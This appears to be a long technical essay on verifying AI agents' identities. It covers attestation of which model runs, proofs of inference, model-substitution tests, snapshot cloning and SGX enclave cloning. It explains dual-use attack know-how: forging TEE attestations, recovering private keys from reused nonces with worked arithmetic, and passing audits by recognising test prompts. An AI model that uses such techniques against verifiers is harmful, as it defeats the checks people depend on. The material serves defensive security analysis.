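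If the laptop breaks before the move and the agent has no second device, it permanently loses control of its identity. Drake intends this, since otherwise a thief could claim to have lost a device and enrol another one. The agent can avoid the problem by enrolling a backup security key in advance. But anyone who holds an enrolled device can sign with it, so the operator has to guard the backup as carefully as the laptop. Someone can also sell an identity by handing over the hardware, although the April version said that nobody could transfer the key.

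The claim about scarcity is weakest on rented cloud servers, where many agents run. These servers usually have virtual TPMs, software imitations that the cloud company can create in any number. Drake puts them in a lower category and doesn't claim that they limit how many identities the company can make. He treats secure areas inside processors similarly, because their owners can often generate more keys. Some secure areas can't prove to a registrar where a key is stored, so the registrar may have to rely on the agent's claim. Drake, whose own company enrols Apple devices this way, warns that a key held in ordinary software could pass the same test.

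A reader usually relies on the registrar for all of this, since the registrar examines the hardware. A dishonest registrar could invent hashes for chips that don't exist and sell a million "hardware" identities. The registry would accept them, because it checks only for duplicates. Drake's remedies are audits and withdrawal of the registrar's accreditation.

Other designs don't try to make identities scarce. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) describes *AAuth*, a protocol in which an agent has a name similar to an email address and its domain publishes the agent's public key. Someone who controls a domain could presumably create any number of agents, but readers could see that they all came from the same domain and judge them together.

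Drake's registry also can't show whether an agent is an AI. He says enrolment implies nothing about an agent's model or behaviour, so a person could plug in a security key, register as an agent and type every message by hand. Wiz found that Moltbook couldn't detect this either. To give each person one vote however many agents they ran, a platform would need to count people, but Drake's system counts devices and doesn't require an agent to have a human operator. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing identity systems have the same gap, since they authenticate software without establishing which human authorised it to act.

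## Showing that the claimed model is the one running

Suppose the forecasting agent's operator has guarded the private key well for forty sessions, but last week replaced the model behind it with a cheaper one without telling anyone. The signatures are still valid, because the keystore signs whatever text it receives. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways an operator can save money like this: switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text can't reliably detect any of them.

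An operator can use hardware that reports which model it loaded, or publish a mathematical proof of the computation. If the operator does neither, outsiders can still compare the agent's answers with those of the claimed model.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

Many server processors from Intel and AMD, and some Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), can run a program in a trusted execution environment. The hardware isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed report of which code it loaded. To tie a model to a key, an operator could use attestation as follows:

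1. The operator publishes the source code of a server program that runs the model and signs its answers. Anyone can compile the code and hash the result.
2. The operator starts the program in a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
3. The program generates a key pair and never releases the private key.
4. The program loads the model's weights and hashes them.
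5. A verifier sends a challenge. The program passes the challenge, the public key and the weights' hash to the processor, which adds them to a report containing the measurement. The processor signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
6. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, compares the measurement with a hash of the published program, and compares the weights' hash with the expected one.

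The third step prevents the operator from signing without the program. If the operator had generated the key elsewhere and loaded it into the program, a copy might still exist outside the program. Including the public key in the report then shows that the key belongs to the measured program. Knauth and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to tie the key of an encrypted connection to an attested program, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026).

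The processor measures the program directly but relies on the program to measure the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a verifier can trust the weights' hash only because the verifier trusts the code that computed it. Hashing a large model takes time, so the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does it once at startup and reuses the hash in later reports.

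The program must also sign only text that the model produced. Otherwise, the operator can have it sign any sentence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a program that puts a hash of its input and output into the report. If the input includes the full prompt, a verifier who sees the prompt can tell whether the operator told the model to repeat a sentence word for word.

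The key inside the environment need not be the agent's lasting key. Once someone has checked the report, the lasting key can sign a certificate for the key inside the environment, as it would for any temporary key.

A verifier who accepts an attestation is trusting several parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, lists what users must assume about the manufacturer: that it put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys secure, issues authentic certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its firmware. Language models usually run on GPUs, so the verifier needs a second report covering the GPU, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) notes that trust in this report also depends on the hardware vendor. Even if the manufacturers are honest, an attestation identifies the program without showing that it works correctly. If the published program has a bug that lets the operator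 replace an answer before signing, its measurement will still match, so someone has to read the source code to find the bug.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published two physical attacks on this hardware, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory and its processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can't fix without changing the hardware. The device for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they had extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines.

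An attacker with such a key can sign a report about a program that never ran. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The team also showed that it could pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads without any protection. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand.

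*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the device. This helps if the agent's operator rents a server from a cloud company that won't let customers open the machines, but not if the operator owns the server, because the operator is the one the verifier is checking. A verifier could therefore ask for evidence of where the machine is, such as a statement from the cloud company.

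Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of the computation avoids relying on a chip manufacturer. Anyone can also check it years later without having the weights, which suits an agent that wants to claim an old forecast. The procedure has four steps:

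1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a hash tree.
2. The operator runs the model on a prompt and records the intermediate numbers.
3. The operator commits to this record and computes a proof that the output follows from the prompt and the committed weights.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output.

Checking a model's computation can take much less work than running the model. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and the operator claims that their product C has rows (4, 10) and (10, 21). The last number should be 20. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 1, and multiplies B by them to get (6, 8). Multiplying A by (6, 8) gives (22, 50), but multiplying C by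 (3, 1) gives (22, 51), so the claim is false.

Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. If the verifier draws the random numbers from a range of billions, a false product has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems often use a related method called sumcheck, in which the verifier doesn't have to read the whole matrices. The random numbers come from a hash of what the operator has already committed to, so the operator can't choose a false answer that fits those numbers.

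A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. A developer that keeps its weights secret needs this property, but it makes the proof harder to construct.

Proofs for language models used to be very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters using a system called zkLLM, after another 986 seconds to commit to the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion. On ordinary processors even small models take a long time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

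Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reduced the cost considerably. Sable proved that Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, had correctly processed a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and recommends the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

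Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and a proof is 18.8 MB. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows a passage of text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but tests them less strictly. Song reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU installation needs to read the same text.

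Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and adding these in a different order can change the last digit. That sometimes changes a word, which can alter everything after it. Song objects that customers therefore get a proof about a substitute for the model they are using. Solberg's answer is to serve the whole-number version to customers as well, but its most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions.

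Song instead proposes that the operator run the ordinary model and prove randomly chosen parts of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth of the computation would require about 6.6 times as many samples. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet shown that the faster version of the system is zero-knowledge.

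Even a complete proof depends on which weights the operator committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a verifier accepts if some weights match the commitment and produce the output. The attack it describes involves weights that make the computation trivial. Anyone can compute the expected commitment for a model whose weights are published, but if the weights are secret, someone trustworthy has to examine them and confirm that they belong to the advertised model.

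Like a hashed forecast, the proof has to cover the agent's public key, for example by including it in the prompt, so that someone who copies the proof can't claim it as their own. The proof doesn't show when or where the model ran. Song describes it as showing that the operator has a valid record of the computation, which the operator could produce after publishing the answer.

### Testing a remote model's answers

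Outsiders can test an agent without its operator's help by sending it prompts and studying the answers. They usually need a trusted copy of the claimed model for comparison, so the method is easiest with public models.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated one such method, model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the remote service and from the trusted copy, then scores how similar each pair of answers is by counting the positions at which they match. The test adds together the average similarity within each of the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

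The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, then measured its power, the proportion of real changes it detects. A test with 5% power would do no better than accusing providers at random. When they simulated a provider storing a smaller model's weights with fewer bits, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using a different model for only some of the answers. With 20% of answers substituted, the test did no better than chance.

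Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The claimed model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and a cheaper model gives each answer half the time. The test scores a matching pair of answers as 1 and any other pair as 0. If the provider substitutes every answer, the test result is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2·0.50 = 0.18. If it substitutes one answer in five, the result falls to 0.0072, which is 25 times smaller and much harder to distinguish from random variation.

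The test also gave false results when honest providers ran the same model with different software. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for such differences by scoring answers with a local copy of the model. They kept false alarms within their limit on all 26 ordinary honest services they tested, across two model families. They could detect 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. So the failures in the 2025 study don't mean that partial substitution is undetectable.

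But a provider that recognises test prompts can answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for all other prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A tester checking an agent's key should also ask the agent to sign its answers. Even then, a statistical test gives little evidence about which model produced any single statement. If the forecasting agent publishes one forecast a day and doesn't answer strangers, a tester would need most of a year to collect 300 answers, and couldn't test the first forecast in isolation.

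*TOPLOC* describes a way to check individual answers. The operator stores a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers as the model writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same weights can later recompute these numbers and compare them with the fingerprint. TOPLOC detected every changed model, prompt and precision setting in its developers' tests, with no false alarms. An agent could sign the fingerprint along with its forecast, but the verifier would still need the weights and the full prompt.

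### Suzuki's network derived from a private key

In all these methods, the operator starts with an unrelated model and key. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) instead calculated a network's weights from its private key. The network ran on an ordinary computer, and a program on Solana, a public blockchain, checked each step. Suzuki used Solana's test network, where the coins have no value.

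The network is tiny. At each step, it combines five input numbers with sixteen numbers that make up its internal state, and produces a new state and five outputs. This takes 16·5 + 16·16 + 5·16 = 416 weights. Suzuki connected them to the key as follows:

1. A standard function called HKDF expands the 32-byte private key into 1,664 bytes, or four for each weight. The same key always gives the same bytes, but they look random to anyone without it.
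2. The operator registers the public key and a hash of the weights on the blockchain, with a zero-knowledge proof that both came from the same private key.
3. At each step, the operator's computer runs the network and produces a proof that it used weights with a particular hash and started from the previous state. It signs a hash of the new state with the private key.
4. The blockchain program checks the proof and signature, and confirms that the weights' hash matches the registered one and that the step continues from the last accepted state.

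The program checks the weights' hash at every step, but it needs the proof that the weights came from the key only at registration. An outsider without the private key would already fail the signature check, so checking the weights mainly constrains the operator, who could otherwise keep the key and quietly change the network, as the forecasting agent's operator did. When Suzuki tried substituting different weights, the program rejected the step because their hash didn't match the registered one.

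Suzuki ran one agent for 2.36 days. It took 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes, and the program accepted all of them. The software on Suzuki's computer restarted twice and continued from the state recorded on the blockchain. In a separate timing test, each proof took about 39 seconds on a GPU.

In another experiment, Suzuki gave two agents with different keys the same series of inputs for 20 steps and measured the distance between their internal states. The average distance was 0.68, above the minimum of 0.1 that Suzuki had set in advance. In 500 simulated pairs with different keys, the smallest average was 0.44. Two agents with the same key had a distance of zero at every step, as expected, since they had the same weights and inputs and the calculation contains no randomness. The experiment confirms that different keys produce networks that behave differently, but not that those networks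 can do anything useful.

Nobody has trained the network, and ordinary training would break its connection to the key, because the program would reject the next step if even one weight changed. An operator who wanted particular behaviour could only generate many keys and choose the one whose random weights came closest to producing it. Suzuki added a way to replace the weights with new ones derived from the same key, but this doesn't improve the network's performance.

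A language model gets its abilities from training, so its operator can't use this method to derive the weights from a key. The operator could publish a hash of the trained weights and sign it, but they could sign the hash of any model with any key. For agents that use language models, Suzuki suggests tying the key to a signed history of prompts and memories and allowing the model to change. Such an agent would be close to Zhao and Zhao's persistent agent, and the key would no longer show which model was running.

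The private key was also stored in plain text on one computer. A thief who copied it could sign as the agent and calculate all its weights. The usual remedies for theft don't work, because an independent new key would produce a different network. Suzuki says the owner of a stolen key would have to abandon the identity and register a new one.

Suzuki also wrote and ran the attacks while holding the agents' keys. The program rejected those attacks, and the weight swap was realistic because an operator would have the key. But the tests don't show how well the system would resist an outsider looking for other weaknesses. Suzuki's argument that it would resist outsiders depends on the signatures, hashes and proofs being secure and correctly implemented.

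In the basic version, the operator can choose the inputs, and so could influence the agent without changing its weights. A later version requires a second key to sign the inputs, but Suzuki held that key too. This version also deducts a small fee from the agent's account at each step and stops the agent when the balance gets too low. It completed 168 steps.

Suzuki acknowledges that for a network with only 416 weights, publishing the weights and letting everyone repeat the calculation would be cheaper than producing proofs. The proofs, however, keep the weights private. With a larger network, checking the proofs on the blockchain wouldn't cost more, but producing them would, roughly in proportion to the amount of computation.

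### When every copy passes

Suppose an operator solved all these problems and could prove, for a trained model of any size, which weights had produced each signed answer. Readers of the forecast would then know that the operator hadn't used a cheaper model, but they still wouldn't know which running copy had written it. Weights are data, so an operator can load the same file on a hundred servers. Each server could report the same correct hash, produce a valid proof and pass the same statistical test.

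Deriving the weights from a key doesn't change this, because anyone who copies the key can recreate the network. Suzuki's two agents with the same key had identical internal states throughout their run, so nobody could have told them apart by examining the networks. The blockchain program would accept only one next step from them, whichever arrived first. A perfect binding between key and model would show that a copy of these weights ran, but not which copy.

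## Copies and restored snapshots that share one key

An operator can copy an agent's memory and private key as easily as its weights. Suppose the forecasting agent's operator saves a snapshot of the whole running system on Monday night. On Tuesday morning, the operator loads it onto a second server while the first keeps running. Both servers now run an agent whose notes describe writing the forecast and whose key can sign a claim to have written it.

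### Why questions can't find the original

An agent's answer to a challenge depends on the challenge, the agent's private key, memory and program, and any random numbers the program draws. At the moment of copying, the original and the copy have the same key, memory and program, and a verifier can send both the same challenge. If the program draws no random numbers, their answers are identical. If it does, the answers may differ, but the copy is as likely as the original to give any particular answer.

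Any test that looks only at answers passes the original and the copy equally often. If the original passes 99% of the time, so does the copy, and a verifier who has to name the original can do no better than guess at random. A longer test doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to a thousand answers taken together. Questions about private history fail because both agents have the same notes. Asking the copy whether it is a copy also fails, unless its memory records the copying.

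Different answers to the same question also don't show whether they came from two copies or from one agent asked twice. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

The argument covers only the moment of copying. Afterwards the two agents receive different inputs, and their memories diverge. Suppose Vera, a verifier, gives the agent on the first server a code word on Tuesday afternoon. On Wednesday only that agent can repeat it, so Vera can tell which agent she spoke to on Tuesday. To conclude that it is the original, she also needs a record that the operator doesn't control, showing that the agent was already running on the first server on Monday. The operator can still defeat her test by copying Tuesday's notes to the second server overnight.

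Vera can also use hardware that nobody can copy to tell the two apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a limit of one instance without tying the agent to hardware. If the first server has a security chip, and the operator published the chip's public key before making the copy, Vera can ask for a signature from the chip as well as one from the agent. But the second server could forward her challenge to the first server's chip and pass the result back, so she also needs a reason to believe that the chip serves only one agent.

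### How a restored snapshot can give away the key

Operators restore snapshots for ordinary reasons, such as recovering from a crash. Many servers run as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and a full snapshot of a virtual machine includes everything in its active memory. That memory may include a random number that the signing program has drawn but not yet used. If so, the program uses the same number each time the operator restores the snapshot.

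In a scheme like Schnorr's, a restored snapshot can reveal the private key if it reuses the original's nonce to sign a different message. In the small example with private key 7 and exponents modulo 11, the original used the nonce 3 to sign a message whose hash was 5, and got s = 5. Suppose the snapshot was taken just before that signature, with the nonce already in memory. The restored copy then signs a message whose hash is 2, and gets s = 3 + 2·7 = 17 ≡ 6 (mod 11). Both signatures are valid and have r = 8, so anyone who compares them can see that the signer repeated a nonce.

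An onlooker who calls the nonce k and the private key x can write two equations:

- 5 = k + 5x
- 6 = k + 2x

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the nonce and leaves 5 − 6 = (5 − 2)x. So x = (5 − 6)/(5 − 2) = 10/3 = 7 (mod 11), because 3·7 = 21 = 10. The same subtraction and division work on full-sized keys and take a laptop a fraction of a second. Anyone who has seen the two signatures, not just the unwanted copy, can then sign as the agent.

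The private key leaks only if copies sign two different messages with the same nonce, since signing the same message again just repeats the signature. But a verifier sends a different challenge each time, so the messages will differ. An attacker who can crash the agent's server, and who knows the operator will restore the last snapshot, could send a new challenge after each restoration and calculate the key from the replies.

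In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) demonstrated the problem on Apache, a widely used web server, running in a virtual machine with a key for DSA, an older signature scheme. In DSA, s = (h + x·r)/k, where h is the message's hash, x is the private key, k is the nonce, and r is computed from k. Two signatures with the same nonce therefore reveal k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then x.

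Before each connection, Apache by default mixed only the time in seconds, a process number and part of the program's working memory into its random numbers. The process number and working memory were the same after each restoration, so an attacker could make the server repeat its random numbers by connecting at the same second on the server's clock. In the first test, one person watched the restored machine's clock and connected by hand when the minute changed, and the server repeated its nonce.

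Ristenpart and Yilek then wrote a script that tried to connect to the server ten times a second. They restored the snapshot five times in each of six set-ups and compared every pair of runs within each set-up. In 30 of the 60 pairs, the server used the same nonce twice, which is enough to compute its key. All 20 pairs run on the virtual machine software VirtualBox repeated a nonce, compared with 10 of 40 on VMware. Setting the server to correct its clock after a restoration didn't reliably prevent the attack, because it often began answering requests before making the correction.

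These attacks used full snapshots. Ristenpart and Yilek did not expect them to work on disk-only snapshots, which make the machine reboot when restored. An operator who backs up only an agent's files is therefore less exposed than one who saves and restores the whole machine.

Restoring a snapshot also resets the operating system's random number generator, so it isn't enough for the signing program to request a new random number at the last moment. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux produced the same sequence of bits each time it resumed from one snapshot. If two copies resume from the same snapshot and each generates a new key pair, they may therefore generate the same one, even if the operator has promised that every copy will have its own key.

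### Nonces calculated from the message

A signer can avoid repeated nonces by calculating each one from the private key and the message. *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Pornin, 2013) gives a procedure for DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA. The signer hashes the message, combines the hash with the private key using HMAC, a keyed hash function, and uses the output as the nonce. Different messages then get unrelated nonces, which nobody without the private key can predict.

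Ed25519 already derives the nonce from the private key and the message. In Josefsson and Liusvaara's specification, the signer hashes the private key to get 64 bytes, turns the first half into the secret number for signing, and hashes the second half with each message to get the nonce.

In the small example, suppose this calculation gives the nonce 3 for the original's message and 9 for the twin's. If the hash of the twin's message is again 2, then s = 9 + 2·7 = 23 = 1 (mod 11). An onlooker who tries the same trick gets (5 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 4/3 = 5 (mod 11), not the private key, 7.

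Existing software can verify Pornin's signatures because verification doesn't depend on how the signer chose the nonce. But someone checking a single signature can't tell whether the signer used his procedure. The procedure protects only signing, and Pornin notes that generating a key pair still requires real randomness.

Ristenpart and Yilek propose a compromise called hedging. The signer draws a random number as usual, hashes it together with the message and the private key, and uses the result as the nonce. If the hash function behaves ideally, the signatures remain unforgeable even when an attacker chooses the random numbers.

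These methods keep the key secret from outsiders, but both copies still have it. Two copies that use Ed25519 can keep signing indefinitely, and they will produce the same 64-byte signature for the same text.

### Detecting a copy with counters and linked logs

A verifier can detect some copies by requiring the agent to number its signed statements in order and remembering the highest number so far. Suppose the operator copies an agent whose last statement was number 40. The original signs statements 41 and 42. The copy then signs its next statement, also numbered 41, and the verifier notices because it has already seen 42.

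A copy that knows about the first two statements can skip to number 43, and the verifier will accept it. When the original then signs its own number 43, it sets off the alarm, although it has followed the rules. If the original signs once a day, the copy may have most of a day before the alarm.

Many security keys use such a counter for website logins, following the rules in W3C's *Web Authentication*, a standard for logging in with key pairs. The counter is meant to let websites detect cloned keys. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains that it is optional, but once a website has seen a number above zero from a key, every later number must be higher. ImperialViolet nevertheless advises websites to ignore the counter.

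A counter mismatch can be hard to interpret. According to a passage of the standard quoted on its mailing list, in *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*, a mismatch doesn't show whether the clone or the original made the current login. The discussion also gives an innocent cause, a race between two requests. If an agent signs requests numbered 43 and 44 in quick succession and 44 arrives first, the verifier sees the counter go backwards even though there is only one agent.

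The standard also lets each website decide whether to reject the login and whether to store the new number. Firstyear (2021), a contributor to the same list, warned about websites that store a number lower than the last one. If Vera replaces her stored 42 with the copy's 41, the copy's next statement, number 42, looks normal. If an attacker gets her to store zero, every later number will pass.

A linked log provides better evidence. Each statement includes a hash of the one before it, as Haber and Stornetta's timestamps did. If two different statements follow statement 40 and both have valid signatures from the agent's key, anyone can see that the history has split, even years later. Linking also makes it harder to skip ahead, because a copy needs statement 42 or its hash before it can write statement 43, although it can read statement 42 if the log is public.

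The table shows what a verifier notices in several situations, all starting with both agents at 40.

| What happens next | What the verifier notices |
|---|---|
| The original signs 41 and 42, then the copy signs 41 | An old number, from the copy |
| The original signs 41 and 42, the copy signs 43, then the original signs 43 | A repeated number, from the original |
| The original signs 41 and 42, then crashes and restarts from a backup, and signs 41 again | An old number, although only one agent is running |
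| The copy signs 41 for a second verifier, who never compares records with the first | Nothing |
| The copy keeps the key but signs nothing | Nothing |
| The operator shuts down the original, and the copy signs 41 | Nothing |
| The operator makes the two agents share a counter and take turns | Nothing |

An honest operator can prevent the false alarm after a crash by having the agent read the public log before it signs anything. Reading the log also matters for the agent's promises, because an agent restored from Monday's backup has no notes of what it promised on Tuesday and may sign a contradictory promise on Wednesday.

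Requiring every statement to appear in a public log exposes a copy that approaches a second verifier, as long as that verifier checks the log. A copy that has signed nothing can't be detected this way, and it may wait years before signing.

When an alarm sounds, the verifier can stop accepting the key but can't settle the matter by asking for another signature from it. The author has to replace the key, as after a theft. Pre-rotation helps only if the snapshot didn't contain the next key.

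### Leases, fencing and a single ledger

Counters and logs work only after both copies have signed. To stop both copies from signing at the same time, the operator can require permission that only one copy should have. Under a lease, a separate service lets one running copy act as the agent for a limited time, say until 14:10, and the copy must renew the lease to continue. If that copy's server fails, the service waits until 14:10 and then gives the lease to another copy.

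Leases can fail when a copy stalls. Suppose copy A checks its lease at 14:09, and then its server freezes for five minutes. When the server recovers, A finishes signing without checking again. Copy B has had the lease since 14:10, so both are now acting as the agent.

Fencing solves this by numbering the leases. A has lease 17 and B has lease 18. Each signed statement must come with a certificate from the lease service that gives the lease number, and verifiers reject any number below the highest they have seen. A verifier that has seen lease 18 therefore rejects A's late statement. One that hasn't will still accept it, unless it checks the current number with the lease service. Zhao and Zhao's authority epoch is a fencing number of this kind.

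This arrangement works well against accidental copies, but an operator who wants two working copies can take the snapshot while the agent holds lease 17, so that both have the same certificate. When the lease expires, the service cannot tell which copy is the original. It can refuse to issue lease 18 twice, but the operator can pass the new certificate from one copy to the other.

A single ledger works without the copies' cooperation. Readers agree to count a statement only after it appears in one particular ledger, which accepts only one successor to each entry. If both copies submit a statement to follow entry 40, the ledger accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other, as the blockchain program in Suzuki's experiment would have done. The operator can still run a hundred copies, but the copies can't give two readers conflicting histories if both readers check the ledger.

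The drawback is that the agent can't make a binding statement offline and has to wait for the ledger each time. The agent can keep a statement private by submitting only a salted hash of it. Readers also have to trust that the ledger won't later remove an entry or show them a different version.

### Cloned enclaves

Trusted execution environments can hide a key from the machine's owner. Intel calls its version SGX and each isolated program an enclave. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) examines whether the owner can still run two enclaves with the same secrets.

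Briongos and Soriente distinguish live cloning, which copies a running program along with its active memory, from non-live cloning, which copies only the code and saved data. Intel's SGX prevents live cloning because the processor encrypts each enclave's memory and tracks which enclave it belongs to. SGX also encrypts saved data with a key that depends on the machine, so an enclave on another machine can't read it. But the owner can start the same program twice on one machine. Both enclaves can then decrypt the same saved data, and both have the same identity in an attestation. According to Briongos and Soriente, Intel acknowledges that there is no mechanism for telling them apart.

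An attested program can generate the agent's signing key and never release it, but if the program saves the key in encrypted form to survive a restart, a second enclave on the same machine can also load it. If the program never saves the key, the agent loses it whenever the server restarts.

Briongos and Soriente analysed 72 applications that use SGX and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against an attacker who splits an application's history. The other three used monotonic counters, hardware counters that can only go up. These counters prevent rollbacks, in which the owner gives an enclave old saved data, because the number stored with the data no longer matches the hardware counter. They don't stop two enclaves from running at once and using the same counter.

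One of the three was BI-SGX, which stores private data for researchers to analyse. Other researchers had shown that its server could swap one stored item for another, and had proposed a monotonic counter as the remedy. Briongos and Soriente implemented that remedy and then defeated it. With the counter starting at 40, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker starts two enclaves and gives each a different item to store.
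2. The first enclave raises the counter to 41, and the attacker pauses it before it reads the result.
3. The second enclave raises the counter to 42.
4. The attacker lets both continue. Both read 42, and each stores its item under that number.

When a researcher asks for item 42, the attacker can supply either one, and the enclave will accept it. If two copies of an agent numbered their statements this way, they could produce contradictory forecasts, both numbered 42 and both apparently backed by the hardware counter. BI-SGX's developers agreed to take cloning into account in later releases.

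*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines the 72 applications in more detail. Nine of the 14 vulnerable ones are databases, in which cloning lets an attacker show two users different versions of the same data. In other cases, the attacker can produce several valid saved states and choose which one the program loads after a restart. The remaining attacks are on programs that hide who made a request by mixing many people's requests together. Splitting those people among several clones mixes each request with fewer others, which makes its sender easier to identify.

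About a fifth of the applications are vulnerable, but that figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in commercial use. The applications came from two curated lists, and many were research projects. Briongos and colleagues left out projects without documentation. They also counted an application as vulnerable only if cloning gave the attacker something useful, so they didn't count programs that can safely run in many copies.

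Briongos and Soriente also built a clone detector called CloneBuster, which uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. Each enclave fills part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long it takes to read back. Enclaves running the same program use the same part, so if a clone is running, the two keep pushing each other's data out and the reads become slower. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy and slowed applications by at most 4%.

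CloneBuster can detect clones only on the same machine. If the operator can load the agent's key into an enclave on a second server, neither enclave will detect the other. The machine's owner can also cause false alarms by filling the relevant part of the cache with other data, which could stop an honest agent from signing.

Protection across machines needs outside help. The ROTE system uses a group of enclaves on different machines to track an application's latest state. But an attacker could clone the group itself during setup, so ROTE relies on a trusted administrator at that stage. A similar system, Narrator, relies on a blockchain instead. An application called Proof of Luck avoids outside help by claiming every monotonic counter on its machine when it starts. A clone then can't start because no counter is available, but neither can any other program that needs one. Briongos and colleagues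 add that SGX applications in the cloud have no hardware monotonic counters at all.

### Who inherits a promise after a split

Suppose the agent signed a promise on Monday, before it was copied, to pay a data supplier $100 on Friday. By Friday there are two agents, A and B, and both have the key and a record of the promise. The supplier is owed $100, not $200, and wants to know which agent has to pay.

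Philosophers have considered a similar problem about people. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discusses an operation imagined by another philosopher, David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half in a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Derek Parfit sees three possible answers to the question of what happened to the man:

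1. He didn't survive. But he would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted his whole brain, and people have survived with half their brains destroyed. So he would presumably have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It is hard to see how he could die merely because the other transplant succeeded too.
2. He survived as one of the two people. But each has as good a claim as the other, so nothing explains why he would be one and not the other.
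3. He survived as both. But the two can live in different cities and never meet, which makes them different people.

A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the objection to the third answer. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. So if both people were the original man, they would be the same person as each other.

Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival. If only one transplant had succeeded, the man would have had everything he could want from survival, because someone would have carried on with his character and memories. When both succeed, his relation to each person is the same in itself as it would have been to the single survivor, and the only difference is that there are two of them. He can't be identical to both, so what he cares about in survival must be something other than identity.

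The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit had assumed part of what he was trying to prove, that psychological continuity is what matters. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) replied that he had argued for this separately. He claimed that, on any plausible view, the man would survive if just one half of his brain were successfully transplanted, and that the double operation leaves him with the same relation to each of the two survivors.

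This reply works only if having a second survivor can't reduce what the first one has. The MIT handout states a version of this premise, that adding a second person who resembles the original can't turn survival into non-survival. The premise is plausible for a person's hopes about the future, but less so for some commitments. If the agent had an exclusive licence to use the supplier's data, B's existence would matter a great deal to the supplier, even if A hadn't changed.

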